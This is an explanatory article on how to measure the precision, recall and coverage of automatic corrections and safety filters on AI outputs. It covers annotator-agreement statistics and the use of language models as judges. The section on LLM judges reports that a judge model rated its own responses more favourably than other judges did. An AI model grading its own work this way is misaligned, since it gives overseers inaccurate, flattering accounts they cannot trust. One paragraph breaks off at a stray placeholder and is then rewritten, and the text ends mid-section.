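# Evaluating the precision and coverage of automatic corrections and safety filters on AI outputs

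## What filters and corrections do to an output, and how the results are counted

In many AI products, an automatic step reads the user's request, the language model's answer or both, and may change what the user receives. Some of these steps correct mistakes, such as a wrong date in a summary. Others, which engineers call filters, guardrails or safeguards, withhold text that the developer has decided not to provide. Here, *intervention* means any automatic change to what the user would have received.

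A correction can spoil a good answer, a filter can turn away a harmless question, and both miss cases they should catch. Whether a correction or filter is worth using depends on how often each of these errors happens. Counting them is harder than it sounds, mostly because people use the same names for different things.

### Rewrites, blocks and fallbacks

A *rewrite* replaces part or all of the text. Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* describes a service that checks a model's answers against the customer's own documents. In its example, a support chatbot gives an interest rate of 5%, the source document gives 4.5%, and the service changes the answer to 4.5%. The service makes the answer match the document, whether or not the document is correct. The document in the example dates from July 2024, so if the bank has since raised its rate to 5%, the correction would make a right answer wrong.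 Microsoft therefore tells customers to keep their sources accurate and up to date.

A *block* withholds the entire text. AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* describes a filter for personal details such as names and phone numbers. In blocking mode, the filter removes the whole response if it detects even one phone number, and the user sees a message that the company wrote in advance. The filter also has a masking mode, a small rewrite that replaces an email address, for example, with a label like {EMAIL}. Google notes in its guidance for developers that most popular chatbots show a canned apology after a block.

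A *fallback* sends the flagged request to a less capable model, and the user gets that model's answer. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes this in a current product. For example, if someone asks Claude Opus 5.5 a virology question that could be used for medicine or for a weapon, the older Opus 5 answers it, and the user sees a notice that the model has switched. If a prompt tries to extract the model's internal reasoning, the product blocks it instead of using a fallback.

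A written rule or a trained classifier usually triggers the intervention. A written rule matches a fixed pattern. For example, AWS lets a company supply a regular expression, a formula for a string of characters, so that the filter catches every booking number in the company's format. Such a rule behaves the same way every time, and a person can read it to find out why it fired.

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples and takes context into account. AWS uses one to detect personal details because pattern matching alone can't always identify them. The same string of digits might be an encryption key or a user ID, depending on the words around it. But a classifier also learns misleading associations from its examples. Google says its Perspective API, which scores comments for toxicity, at first gave higher scores to comments that mentioned certain identity groups. This probably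 happened because comments containing words like "Black" or "gay" are more often abusive, and a classifier can overgeneralise by treating the words themselves as signs of abuse.

Developers put filters and corrections in different places. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, describes deployments with one guard on the user's prompt and another on the model's response. Placement affects how results are counted, because a guard on the prompt acts before the model answers, and nobody can examine the answer it prevented unless the developer generates it separately.

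### The outcome table

To judge an intervention, an evaluator needs to know what state the output was in beforehand and what the intervention did to it. An output is *faulty* if it needed intervention and *sound* if it did not. Suppose a correction step handles 10,000 outputs, of which 1,000 are faulty. It changes 400 of them: 280 get better, 40 get neither better nor worse, and 80 get worse. All 280 improvements are to faulty outputs, as are 25 of the 40 neutral changes and 20 of the 80 harmful ones.

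| Before the step | Better | Changed, no effect | Worse | Untouched | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 280 fixed | 25 still faulty | 20 worse than before | 675 missed | 1,000 |
| Sound | none | 15 harmless changes | 60 damaged | 8,925 rightly untouched | 9,000 |
| Total | 280 | 40 | 80 | 9,600 | 10,000 |

(The table treats every improvement as a complete repair, which real corrections often are not.)

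The large cell at the bottom right is easy to forget, but it counts the outputs that were rightly left alone, which are most of the outputs a good step handles. *LangMark* (2025), a dataset for testing the automatic correction of machine translations, treats deciding whether to edit at all as a critical part of the job, since some segments are best left as they are. Every model in its tests made fewer edits than the human linguists did. This could mean that the models were cautious or that they failed to notice errors, and we can tell which only by counting the outputs that needed a correction separately from those that were rightly left alone.

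Blocks and fallbacks fit the same table if a faulty output is defined as one that the policy prohibits. Blocking a prohibited output counts as a repair, and blocking an acceptable one counts as damage. A fallback to a weaker model can also count as neutral, for example when that model answers an easy health question as well as the stronger one would have.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions*, used a four-cell version of this table to study 29 open-weight language models that reconsidered their own answers without any new information. The cells record whether an answer was right or wrong before and after the second pass. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, Llama-3.1-8B turned 381 wrong answers into right ones and 44 right answers into wrong ones, which raised its accuracy by 25.5 percentage points. Despite this gain, it lost 19% of the 230 answers it had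 first gotten right. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B became less accurate on a set of yes-or-no reading questions because it corrected 122 wrong answers but changed 159 right answers to wrong ones.

A net change near zero is even less informative. OLMo-3-7B had 533 right answers on the arithmetic set both before and after revision. In the paired records, no answer went from right to wrong or from wrong to right, because the checking step kept the original answer, explicitly or by default, in 1,301 of 1,319 cases. Phi-4-reasoning-plus had a net loss of only four right answers on the same problems, but revision had corrected 27 wrong answers and made 31 right answers wrong.

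The four-cell version counts a wrong answer that changes into a different wrong answer in the same cell as a wrong answer that never changed. This hardly matters for yes-or-no questions, where any change of answer flips it from right to wrong or back, but it matters a good deal for arithmetic. Llama-3.1-8B had 708 answers that were wrong both times, and it is impossible to tell from the counts how many of those it changed. The share of its changes that helped could therefore be anywhere from 34% to 90%. To measure that share, evaluators have to record changes from one wrong answer to another separately.

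### The measures

All the basic measures come from dividing one part of the table by another.

| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | faulty outputs ÷ all outputs | 1,000 ÷ 10,000 = 10% |
| Coverage | changed outputs ÷ all outputs | 400 ÷ 10,000 = 4% |
| Precision | improved outputs ÷ changed outputs | 280 ÷ 400 = 70% |
| Recall | improved outputs ÷ faulty outputs | 280 ÷ 1,000 = 28% |
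| False positive rate | changed sound outputs ÷ all sound outputs | 75 ÷ 9,000 = 0.8% |
| Net gain | improved outputs − worsened outputs | 280 − 80 = 200 |

For a blocking classifier, "flagged" replaces "changed", and "flagged and actually prohibited" replaces "improved". Coverage is then often called the flag rate. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) defines precision for conversations as how often the flagged ones are actually unsafe, and recall as the fraction of unsafe ones that the system detects.

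The precision of 70% uses all 400 changes as its denominator. Excluding the 40 neutral changes reduces the denominator to 360 and raises precision to 78%. Both figures are honest, but the difference is large enough that it can decide a comparison between two products, so a report has to state its denominator. Of the 400 changes, 20% did harm and 10% did nothing, so a precision of 70% should not be read as meaning that 30% of changes do harm.

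Recall should likewise count only the faulty outputs that the correction step improved. The step changed 325 faulty outputs and improved 280 of them, so its recall is 28%. Counting all 325 would raise that to 32.5% by including failed repairs. This problem doesn't arise with a plain block, because flagging a prohibited output also stops it.

The false positive rate, at less than 1%, looks much better than the precision, though both describe the same system. The false positive rate divides by the 9,000 sound outputs, while precision divides by the 400 changes. The gap between the two figures widens as faults get rarer, so a filter can have a very low false positive rate and still be wrong most of the times it fires.

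Net gain hides a wrinkle as well. The step improved 280 outputs and worsened 80, a net gain of 200. But the number of faulty outputs fell by 220, from 1,000 to 780, because 20 of the worsened outputs were faulty already and could not become faulty a second time. Zhang's accuracy figures follow the second way of counting, and Zhang gives an identity for it:

change in accuracy = (share wrong at the start × recovery rate) − (share right at the start × harm rate)

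The recovery rate is the fraction of wrong answers that the step repairs, and the harm rate is the fraction of right answers that it breaks. In the example these are 28% and 0.67%, and the formula gives 0.10 × 0.28 − 0.90 × 0.0067, or 2.2 points, which matches the 220. If the step keeps both rates but follows a better model, one that errs in only 1% of its outputs, it repairs 28 outputs per 10,000 and breaks about 66, so it does more harm than good. This is a good reason to distrust any figure for a correction step that is reported without the error rate of the model it follows.

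People who want a single number for precision and recall together usually take the *F-beta score*:

F-beta = (1 + β²) × precision × recall ÷ (β² × precision + recall)

The evaluator chooses β. At β = 1, the score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is closer to the lower of the two. A β above 1 gives more weight to recall, and a β below 1 gives more weight to precision. With precision at 70% and recall at 28%, the example scores 0.40 at β = 1, 0.54 at β = 0.5 and 0.32 at β = 2.

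The score is useful for ranking systems but doesn't describe them well. A system with the two figures swapped, 28% precision and 70% recall, also scores 0.40 at β = 1, but it would change 2,500 outputs to improve 700, while the original changed 400 to improve 280. The score also leaves out the sound outputs that the step correctly left alone. And β sets the relative weight of precision and recall, which is only loosely related to how much harm a damaged answer or a missed error does. The net gain doesn't reflect that harm either, since it counts every repair and every breakage equally.

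### The same words elsewhere

"Coverage" is the most confusing term. Here it means the share of outputs on which a filter steps in, but it means nearly the opposite in selective classification, a branch of machine learning where a model may decline to answer when it is unsure. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the expected share of cases for which the model makes a prediction, and calls the remainder the rejection rate. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) uses the same definition. A bank's credit model that decides 96% of loan applications and passes the other 4% to a human banker therefore has a coverage of 96%, while a filter that steps in on 4% of outputs has a coverage of 4%. Researchers in selective classification look for the highest coverage they can get at a given error rate, but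 applying that goal to a filter would be a serious mistake because it would favor filters that step in more often.

"Coverage" can also mean something close to recall. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which announces two models with strong abilities in biology and hacking, Anthropic writes that its safeguards need broad coverage, meaning that they need to reach a wide range of misuse. A filter could have broad coverage in this sense and still fire on very few requests.

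The term "precision" is only slightly safer. *Bring More Attention to Syntactic Symmetry for Automatic Postediting* (2023), a paper on correcting machine translations, scores its system on whether the sentences it edited were already imperfect, regardless of whether the edits helped. The example scores 81% by that standard, since 325 of its 400 changes were to faulty outputs. *S²R* (2025), a paper on training language models to check their own work, uses "correct precision", the share of answers approved by the checker that are right. If leaving an output alone counts as approval, the example scores 93% (8,925 of 9,600). The same system can therefore have a precision of 70, 78, 81 or 93%, depending on which of several reasonable definitions is used.

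Harm is also defined in more than one way. *S²R* reports a correct-to-incorrect rate, which is the same measure as Zhang's harm rate, the share of initially correct answers that become incorrect. In the example, that rate is 0.7%, but harmful changes are 20% of all changes, so a vendor and a critic could cite different figures and both be accurate.

### Choices to make before counting

An evaluator can count edits, sentences, responses, sessions or users, and the choice changes the figures a lot. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, a sevenfold difference for the same behaviour. Its figures on suicide, 0.15% of users and 0.05% of messages, are harder to compare because their definitions also differ. The user figure covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure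 also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

Counting in small units, such as requests, makes a system that intervenes rarely in long conversations look better. If a filter flags 1% of requests at random, about a third of 40-request sessions will contain at least one flag. (Real flags cluster in certain topics, so the true share would be lower.) In Anthropic's product, when a flag switches a conversation to a weaker model, it stays on that model unless the user switches back. If the third message of twenty is flagged, the count is one flagged request in twenty, but the weaker model may write eighteen of the twenty answers.

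A rewrite can contain several edits, so its measured precision depends on whether edits or whole responses are counted. If four edits make small improvements and a fifth reverses the meaning, precision is 80% by edit, but most readers would call the response as a whole worse than the original.

The reported rate depends on which outputs are counted, as well as on the unit. Anthropic reported at the launch of Claude Fable 5 that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The DeepLearning.AI article *Claude's Benchmark Problems* shows a fallback rate of 100% for the same model on the ProgramBench benchmark. Both figures can be correct, since the first describes average use and the second describes one set of test tasks. A customer whose work resembles ProgramBench should expect a rate closer to the second figure.

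**The comparison.** The right baseline is the output as it would have been without the step. For corrections this is simple, because the original still exists. The organisers of WMT_PLACEHOLDER

*(Correction: the paragraph above breaks off at a stray marker I left in by mistake. The version below replaces it, and the section continues from there.)*

The right baseline for a correction or filter is the output as it would have been without it. For corrections this is simple, because the original still exists. WMT (2025), the machine translation conference, ranks entries in its correction task by the difference in COMET, an automatic quality score, between the corrected and original translations. For filters, someone has to produce the missing version for comparison. AWS offers a setting in which its filter reports what it finds but lets the original output through. OpenAI compared ChatGPT's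 responses with and without its "safety summaries", part of its work on recognising risk that emerges over time, and found that users had no meaningful preference in everyday chats. That result applies to the "sound" row of the table, but not to the rare dangerous conversations for which the feature exists.

Using the wrong baseline can credit a step with gains that came from another part of the system. Zhang tested gates, small classifiers that decide whether a model should revise its answer. With a gate, Llama-3.1-8B rose from 17.4% to 43.6% on the arithmetic problems, but revising every answer already gave 43.0%, so the gate added only 0.6 percentage points. On a causal reasoning test, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B reached 83.7% when it revised every answer, but stayed at its original 56.1% with the gate. Similarly, a safety filter's block prevents nothing if the main model would have declined the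 request anyway, so counting that block overstates the filter's benefit.

An output can be called faulty only once someone has written down what the filter should stop. OpenAI uses detailed guides, called taxonomies, to describe sensitive conversations and the responses it wants, and it warns that its estimates may change materially as it refines these taxonomies. Google advises developers to check a ready-made classifier against their own policy goals, since its maker may have defined violations differently.

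A flag can be correct under a broad policy yet prevent no harm. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocked almost all biology queries when it launched the model, because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic. The block included a "safety margin" of questions that were very likely benign. After Anthropic narrowed the filter in August 2026, it still covered dual-use research, which can serve good or bad ends. For example, developers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, so a flag on a request for help with that work can be correct under the policy even though the scientist intends no harm.

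A filter's measured precision can vary widely depending on what counts as a correct flag. In a made-up sample of 100 flagged biology requests, 2 come from people who mean harm, 58 from honest scientists doing dual-use research, and 40 from people asking everyday questions that fall inside the filter's safety margin. Precision is 100% if the policy is to block all biology, 60% if the policy covers only harmful and dual-use requests, and 2% if only requests made with harmful intent count as correct flags. Anthropic calls the flags in the margin false positives, so it does not claim the 100% figure.

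Many readers would like to have the last figure, but usually nobody can measure it. Anthropic points out that capable attackers disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research, and the text of a request rarely shows who sent it. Evaluators therefore label requests by whether they violate the written policy, so their precision figures depend on how broad that policy is.

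## Labelling changes when annotators disagree

Two annotators applying the same written policy can disagree about whether an output breaks it or whether a correction made the output better. Every figure in the outcome table depends on these judgments, so an evaluator needs to know how often annotators disagree and why.

### A labelling procedure

Suppose a correction step has changed a paragraph of a summary. The annotator gets the source document and both versions of the paragraph, unlabelled and in random order. Annotators who know which version is the correction may assume it is better. The random order also prevents a habit of preferring the left-hand text from favouring either version overall.

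Some interventions cannot be disguised, because anyone will recognise a canned apology or a label like {EMAIL}. For blocks, the evaluator can mix flagged outputs with unflagged ones, show annotators each one in its original form, and ask whether it breaks the policy. The annotators should not learn what the filter did until they have finished.

For each pair, annotators choose the better version or answer "no difference". Without that option, they have to guess about neutral changes. In the earlier example, 40 of the 400 changes had no effect. If annotators had to choose and split those 40 evenly, measured precision would rise from 70% to 75%, and the share of harmful changes from 20% to 25%. But the option lowers agreement, because people differ on how small a difference they ignore. *MindTailor* (2026), a paper on emotional support from language models, cites an earlier study that found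 human agreement of about 63% with ties counted as an answer and 81% with ties left out. The higher figure omits the closest cases, so evaluators should publish it only alongside the lower one.

The annotator also records whether each version is acceptable, because a change can improve a text and still leave it faulty. Severity needs a separate entry because the label "worse" doesn't distinguish a stray comma from a wrong drug dose. The scale can be short. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), a collection of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, uses the grades benign, debatable, moderate and extreme.

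At least two people label each item without seeing each other's answers. They need some training, though training can also push them into agreeing. For *How Far are We from Fully Automatic High Quality Grammatical Error Correction?*, Bryant and Ng (2015) hired freelancers to correct student essays and gave them feedback on the first two essays to make sure everyone understood the error categories. To preserve each freelancer's judgement, Bryant and Ng did not say which errors to mark unless the freelancer had overlooked something obvious.

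When labels differ, an adjudicator reads the item, the annotators' reasons and the policy, then decides on the label. For the 350 conversations in the smaller part of DICES, one trust-and-safety expert gave a label with a reason, and a pool of five experts then verified it. The adjudicator should also review some of the items the annotators agreed on, since two annotators can make the same mistake.

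The evaluator keeps every original vote next to the final decision. If a three-to-two split is overwritten with "harmful", it looks the same as a unanimous label. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024), a position paper on human labelling, cites research in which keeping the disagreement improved the models trained on the labels and brought out minority views.

### Agreement and chance

Raw agreement, the share of items on which two annotators give the same label, is easy to read but looks too good when one label is much more common than the other. Two people who call nearly everything benign will agree most of the time even if they never look at the text. *Cohen's kappa* allows for this:

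κ = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each annotator assigned labels at random, using each label at their own overall rate. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the same agreement as chance.

Suppose annotators A and B label 1,000 outputs:

| | B: harmful | B: benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: harmful | 10 | 10 | 20 |
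| A: benign | 10 | 970 | 980 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The two annotators agree on 980 of the 1,000 outputs, or 98%. Each calls 2% of the outputs harmful, so chance agreement is 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.98, or 96.08%. Kappa is then (0.98 − 0.9608) ÷ (1 − 0.9608), which is only 0.49.

*Krippendorff's alpha* starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − D_o ÷ D_e

D_o is the share of label pairs on the same item that differ, and D_e is the share that would differ if someone shuffled all the labels among the items. With two categories, D_e = 2 × n_h × n_b ÷ (n × (n − 1)), where n_h and n_b count the harmful and benign labels and n is their total. The table holds 40 harmful and 1,960 benign labels, so D_e is 3.92%, D_o is 2%, and alpha is also 0.49. The two statistics nearly always match in a case this simple. Alpha is more flexible because it works with any number of annotators and with missing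 labels. On a severity scale, it can also count a disagreement between "benign" and "extreme" as worse than one between "benign" and "debatable".

The figure is so low because harm is rare. Chance alone yields 96% agreement, so the annotators could exceed it by less than four percentage points, and their 20 disagreements reduced that margin by two points. If half the outputs were harmful and the annotators still disagreed on 20, kappa would be 0.96. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) lists this effect among the paradoxes of agreement statistics and credits Feinstein and Cicchetti with describing it.

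For a safety filter, though, the low figure is more useful. The two annotators made 40 harmful labels, of which only 20 match, so their agreement on harm is 50%. Their agreement on benign outputs, calculated the same way, is 99%. An evaluator should publish both percentages, the four counts in the table and an interval, because the result depends largely on the 30 outputs that at least one annotator labelled harmful. A rough 95% interval for this kappa is 0.27 to 0.71.

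Some researchers also report *Gwet's AC1*, whose estimate of chance agreement stays low when one label dominates. For this table, AC1 is 0.98, which is close to the raw agreement and obscures the disagreement over harm, so AC1 shouldn't replace kappa in a report on a filter.

The same pattern appears in real data. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes a study of 24,000 tweets with a reported agreement of 92%. Only 5% of the tweets were labelled hate speech by a majority of annotators, and only 1.3% were labelled hate speech unanimously. So annotators disagreed about the great majority of tweets that might be hate speech.

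### When label errors outnumber the harm

A second problem is that when harm is rare, most outputs marked harmful can be benign, even if annotators agree on nearly every output. Suppose 100 of 100,000 outputs are harmful (a prevalence of 0.1%). The annotators recognise all 100, but they also wrongly mark 1% of the 99,900 benign outputs as harmful, which adds 999 false positives. Only about 9% of the 1,099 outputs marked harmful are then truly harmful.

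These labels put prevalence at 1.1%, eleven times the true rate. They would also make a filter that blocked exactly the 100 harmful outputs appear to have a recall of 9%, because the 999 harmless outputs labelled harmful would count as misses. Overlooking harmful outputs has little effect on the share of outputs labelled harmful that really are. If the annotators overlooked 20 of the 100, that share would fall from 9.1% to 7.4%.

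A second reading helps a lot and takes little work, since only 1,099 outputs need it. If the second reader has the same error rate as the first and errs independently, it leaves about 10 of the 999 mistakes, and 91% of the remaining outputs are harmful.

The two readers' mistakes are probably not independent, however. Readers tend to make mistakes on *hard negatives*, acceptable items that closely resemble prohibited ones. A parent's question about which cleaning products are dangerous to mix may mislead the second reader for the same reason it misled the first. The second reading also can't recover harmful outputs that the first reader passed, and finding those requires rereading a sample of the outputs marked benign.

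### Mistakes and differences of opinion

Annotators can disagree without anyone making an error. An annotator who disagrees with the others may have misread the comment, or may have read it correctly and not found it offensive. A clearer definition doesn't always help. Gordon and colleagues cite a study in which giving annotators a definition of hate speech did little to improve their agreement.

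A better way to tell mistakes from opinions is to ask the same annotator the same question again, after enough time for them to forget their first answer. If the two answers differ, at least one was a slip or reflected a passing mood. If two annotators give opposite answers and each gives the same answer again later, the disagreement is probably real.

Gordon and colleagues turned this idea into a calculation. They call the answer that a person would give most often their *primary label*, and they estimate p, the chance that any single answer departs from it. On a yes-or-no question, people contradict themselves when exactly one of their two answers departs from the primary label, so the rate of self-contradiction is

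r = 2p × (1 − p)

The researchers measured r in a set of 1.8 million online comments from Jigsaw, a Google unit. Each comment had 4 to 10 annotators, and the set included about 100,000 repeated labels. Among comments that 55% to 60% of annotators had called toxic, r was 29.1%, which gives a p of 17.6%. Removing that much noise turns a 60 to 40 split into one of about 65 to 35, so most of the disagreement over these comments was a real difference of opinion.

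They then scored classifiers against each person's primary label instead of a single majority label. They measured ROC AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. One toxicity classifier's score fell from 0.973 against majority labels to 0.726 against primary labels. Its precision barely changed, from 0.527 to 0.514, but its recall dropped from 0.827 to 0.499. This is probably because many "toxic" votes fall on comments that most people accept, and each of those votes now counts as a miss.

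No classifier could do much better on these comments. One that always matched the majority would score 0.73, a ceiling that the researchers compare with the best published model's 0.95. In judging the credibility of articles, such a classifier would agree with 63% of individual opinions, compared with 91% in recognising objects in photographs. The ceiling depends on the method, and a version of the calculation that needs no repeated labels gives 0.81 for toxicity. Either way, a developer who reports a score near 1 for a toxicity filter has measured agreement with a majority, and many users will still object to the filter's decisions.

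DICES shows that experts and ordinary users also disagree with each other. Its conversations come from people who tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. For the smaller part, 123 Americans each rated the last reply in all 350 conversations by answering 16 safety questions with yes, no or unsure. The researchers dropped 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104 ratings per conversation. The larger part has 990 conversations, each with 60 to 70 ratings from raters in India and the United States.

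In the smaller part, the crowd's majority vote differed from the expert label on 34% of conversations. The expert chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" on 30% of all conversations, and the reverse happened on 4%. The crowd was more lenient even though a single yes to any of the 16 questions made a person's overall rating "unsafe".

That gap is large enough to decide how good a filter looks. If the experts had called half of the conversations unsafe, a filter that copied their labels exactly would have a precision of 100% by their standard and 40% by the crowd's. Since the experts also write the guidelines for raters, they may apply the policy more faithfully, while the crowd may be closer to what users would object to. (Deliberate provocations are harder to label than everyday requests, so 34% is not an estimate for ordinary traffic.)

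Annotators can also disagree about corrections because several answers are right. Bryant and Ng had ten annotators correct the same 50 essays. The most active made 5,560 edits and the least active 2,391. One sentence began "To put it in the nutshell". Eight people changed "the" to "a", and two of them also cut "To put it". One wrote "In summary" and one left the phrase alone. No two people produced the same complete sentence. Kappa counts all of these differences as disagreements, though a reader might accept any of the versions. Bryant and Ng conclude that kappa is less informative in fields like this.

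The choice of annotator also changed the measured quality of a correction system. The leading system in Bryant and Ng's comparison had a precision of 40% against one person's corrections and 25% against another's, for the same output. When they scored each annotator against the other nine, using whichever of the nine matched best for each sentence, the average F-beta score at β = 0.5 was 73%. An evaluator can avoid part of this problem by asking annotators whether a proposed correction is acceptable, rather than whether they would have made the same one.

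### Turning votes into labels

The usual way to combine votes is to take the majority. Wallace, Cai and colleagues call this optimal when the annotators are unbiased experts, but on subjective tasks they got better results by weighting annotators' labels by their voting patterns.

Majority votes can also change with the choice of annotators. If 40% of people would call an output harmful, a random panel of three will call it harmful 35% of the time, and a panel of five 32% of the time. Reducing that rate to 2% takes a panel of about a hundred. Even then, 40% of people still hold the minority view. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023), a study of how people perceive classification mistakes, notes that extra annotations don't necessarily make the majority more reliable, and cites a finding that the level of disagreement usually stays constant.

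A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene proposed a more careful method in 1979. Their model assumes that each item has one true label and that each annotator has typical error rates. The method starts with a rough guess at the true labels, uses it to estimate each annotator's error rates, then uses those rates to improve the guess. It repeats the last two steps until the estimates barely change.

For example, annotator A marks 90% of harmful outputs, while B and C each mark only 40%, and all three wrongly mark 1% of benign ones. A calls an output harmful, and B and C call it benign. The majority label is "benign". If 10% of outputs are harmful, though, the odds of harm are

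(0.1 ÷ 0.9) × (0.90 ÷ 0.01) × (0.60 ÷ 0.99)² = 3.7

or a probability of 79%. The model trusts A because B and C often overlook harm. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the same three votes give a probability of just 3%.

The model works well if disagreement comes from carelessness. If B and C understood the output and think it acceptable, the model will still count their view as an error. It also assumes that annotators err independently given the true label, and hard negatives break that assumption.

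A *soft label* records the share of annotators who call an output harmful, so an output that 60% of them call harmful gets the label 0.6. Suppose a filter flags 100 outputs. All annotators call 50 of them harmful, and 60% of annotators call each of the other 50 harmful. By majority vote, the filter's precision is 100%. With soft labels it is 80%, which is the average share of people who would agree with a flag. Soft labels don't settle what the filter should do with a disputed output, because it must still either block the output or let it through.

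An average can also hide whose labels were outvoted. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) points out that majority voting overrides the labels of minority groups. Its system predicts how each annotator would label an item, so a developer can choose a jury of annotators whose votes count, for instance one with more women when the subject is online harassment. In a field test, practitioners put together diverse juries that changed 14% of the outcomes.

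An evaluator can get some of the same benefit by reporting a filter's precision separately for each group of annotators. This is risky when the groups are small. In the smaller part of DICES, only 13 of the 104 usable raters were multiracial. Latine raters agreed with each other most on one measure of agreement, but White raters did on two others. It is safer to choose the groups before looking at the results.

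The right method depends on the policy. Whether a response contains a customer's phone number has one answer, so adjudication or the Dawid and Skene model makes sense. If the policy forbids "offensive" content, the label depends partly on how people react, so evaluators should report the spread of votes. For the many policies in between, evaluators can calculate precision twice, first counting as harmful only the outputs that every annotator labelled harmful, then counting all those that at least one annotator did. In the table of 1,000 outputs, 10 are harmful by the first count and 30 by the second.

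### Language models as annotators

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so evaluators often use a language model, called an *LLM judge*, instead. Recent results are good for some kinds of content and poor for others.

In *Chain of Risk* (2026), a study of unsafe reasoning in language models, LLM judges and people rated a balanced sample of 80 items. The kappa between judges and people was 0.74 on whether a final response was unsafe, and the judges agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with one another. *Lost in Delusion* (2026), which tested how chatbots treat users with delusions or in distress, found an alpha between people and three LLM judges of 0.74 to 0.86 on its safety measures, but only 0.17 to 0.57 on empathy. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges were better at identifying explicit harm,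 such as violence, than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance.

Small models can agree much less often. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), a paper on repairing the safety of fine-tuned models, used three judges with 4 to 27 billion parameters to label some 280,000 responses. The judges were unanimous on about 22% of them. Three judges choosing at random between two labels would be unanimous 25% of the time. The paper still bases its headline results on the judges' majority vote.

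Good agreement on a balanced sample is also weak evidence that a judge will work well when harm is rare. If half of a sample is unsafe, a kappa of 0.74 corresponds to about 87% agreement. Suppose a judge mislabels 13% of harmful items and 13% of harmless ones. If only 0.1% of items are harmful, less than 1% of the items it flags will be harmful. The error rate should be lower on ordinary traffic, which contains many obviously benign requests, but it still needs to be measured there.

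LLM judges may also be more lenient than experts. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, removed the latter half of the user's last message from 50 medical conversations and tested whether four models noticed that information was missing. On a blinded sample of 50 responses, four LLM judges rated between 66% and 84% as appropriate, while two independent clinicians accepted 52% and 70%. All the judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician, but only one was clearly more lenient than the other. Requiring all four judges to approve a response didn't remove the problem, since the stricter clinician rejected about a quarter of the 31 responses that met this standard. The study is small and its single author also served as a third rater, but the comparison with the two clinicians doesn't depend on his labels.

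The same study tested whether models favour their own responses when judging. GPT-5.5 rated 86% of its own responses as appropriate, while the other three judges gave that rating to 70% of them on average. Part of the gap arose because GPT-5.5 was lenient towards every model. After adjusting for that, Afrasyab found a difference of 11 points, but 50 conversations are too few to distinguish this from chance. Across all four models, the tendency to favour their own responses was statistically significant.

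Afrasyab studied models that grade their own answers, but a filter and a judge built on the same model could plausibly share blind spots in a similar way. Suppose a filter catches 50 of 100 harmful outputs, and the judge labels those 50 as harmful but only 10 of the 50 the filter missed. The evaluator would count 60 harmful outputs and report a recall of 83%, when the true figure is 50%. Using a judge from another company reduces this risk, but models from different companies can make the same mistakes, so people also need to check some of the outputs both the filter and the judge passed.

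Safety filters can prevent a model from judging responses. Afrasyab could not use GPT-5.5 to grade the answers to the complete medical conversations because OpenAI's moderation rejected every request. In the main test, xAI's moderation blocked 2 of the 200 responses Grok 4.3 was supposed to judge, on biosafety grounds. Dropping such items from a filter evaluation would remove some of the content that matters most.

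A sample with both human and LLM labels lets an evaluator correct for a judge's known errors. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a formula from medical testing. For the precision of a correction step, it is

true precision = (judged precision + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of helpful changes that the judge labels helpful, and specificity is the share of other changes that it labels unhelpful. If a judge with 95% sensitivity and 70% specificity labels 75.5% of changes helpful, the corrected precision is (0.755 − 0.30) ÷ (0.95 − 0.30), or 70%.

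The correction adds uncertainty. With 1,000 judged changes and 200 human labels, half on helpful changes and half on unhelpful ones, the 95% interval is about 7 points either way. Without the judge, 200 human labels on randomly chosen changes would give an interval of about 6 points either way. So this judge isn't worth using, although a more accurate one could be. Lee and colleagues work out when a judge does better than human labels alone. They also assume that people agree, or have settled their disagreements by a fixed rule, so any bias in the adjudication carries over into the corrected figure.

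When harm is rare, the correction needs a very large sample of human-labelled outputs. Suppose 0.1% of outputs are harmful, and a judge catches all of them but also wrongly marks 1% of benign outputs. It marks 1.1% of outputs as harmful, and the formula returns the right answer if the 1% false positive rate is exact. An evaluator who estimated that rate from 1,000 human-checked benign outputs could be off by 0.6 percentage points, six times the prevalence of harm. Cutting the error to 0.05 points would take about 150,000 benign outputs. It takes far less human labelling to screen outputs with the judge first, then have people check everything it marks as harmful and a random sample of what it passes.

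## Scoring automatic rewrites

The alternative to any system that edits text is to leave the text alone, which requires no work and can't make it worse. Researchers who build automatic correctors for machine translation call this the "do-nothing" baseline, and their systems have performed worse than it more than once.

### Improved and worsened translations

In *automatic post-editing*, a system receives a sentence and its machine translation and may change the translation. WMT has run contests in this task since 2015. The references are versions of the same machine translations that people have corrected by hand for the organisers. The main score is the *translation edit rate* (TER), the number of word insertions, deletions, replacements and moves needed to turn a text into the reference, as a percentage of the reference's length. A lower TER is better, and the do-nothing baseline is the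 TER of the untouched translations.

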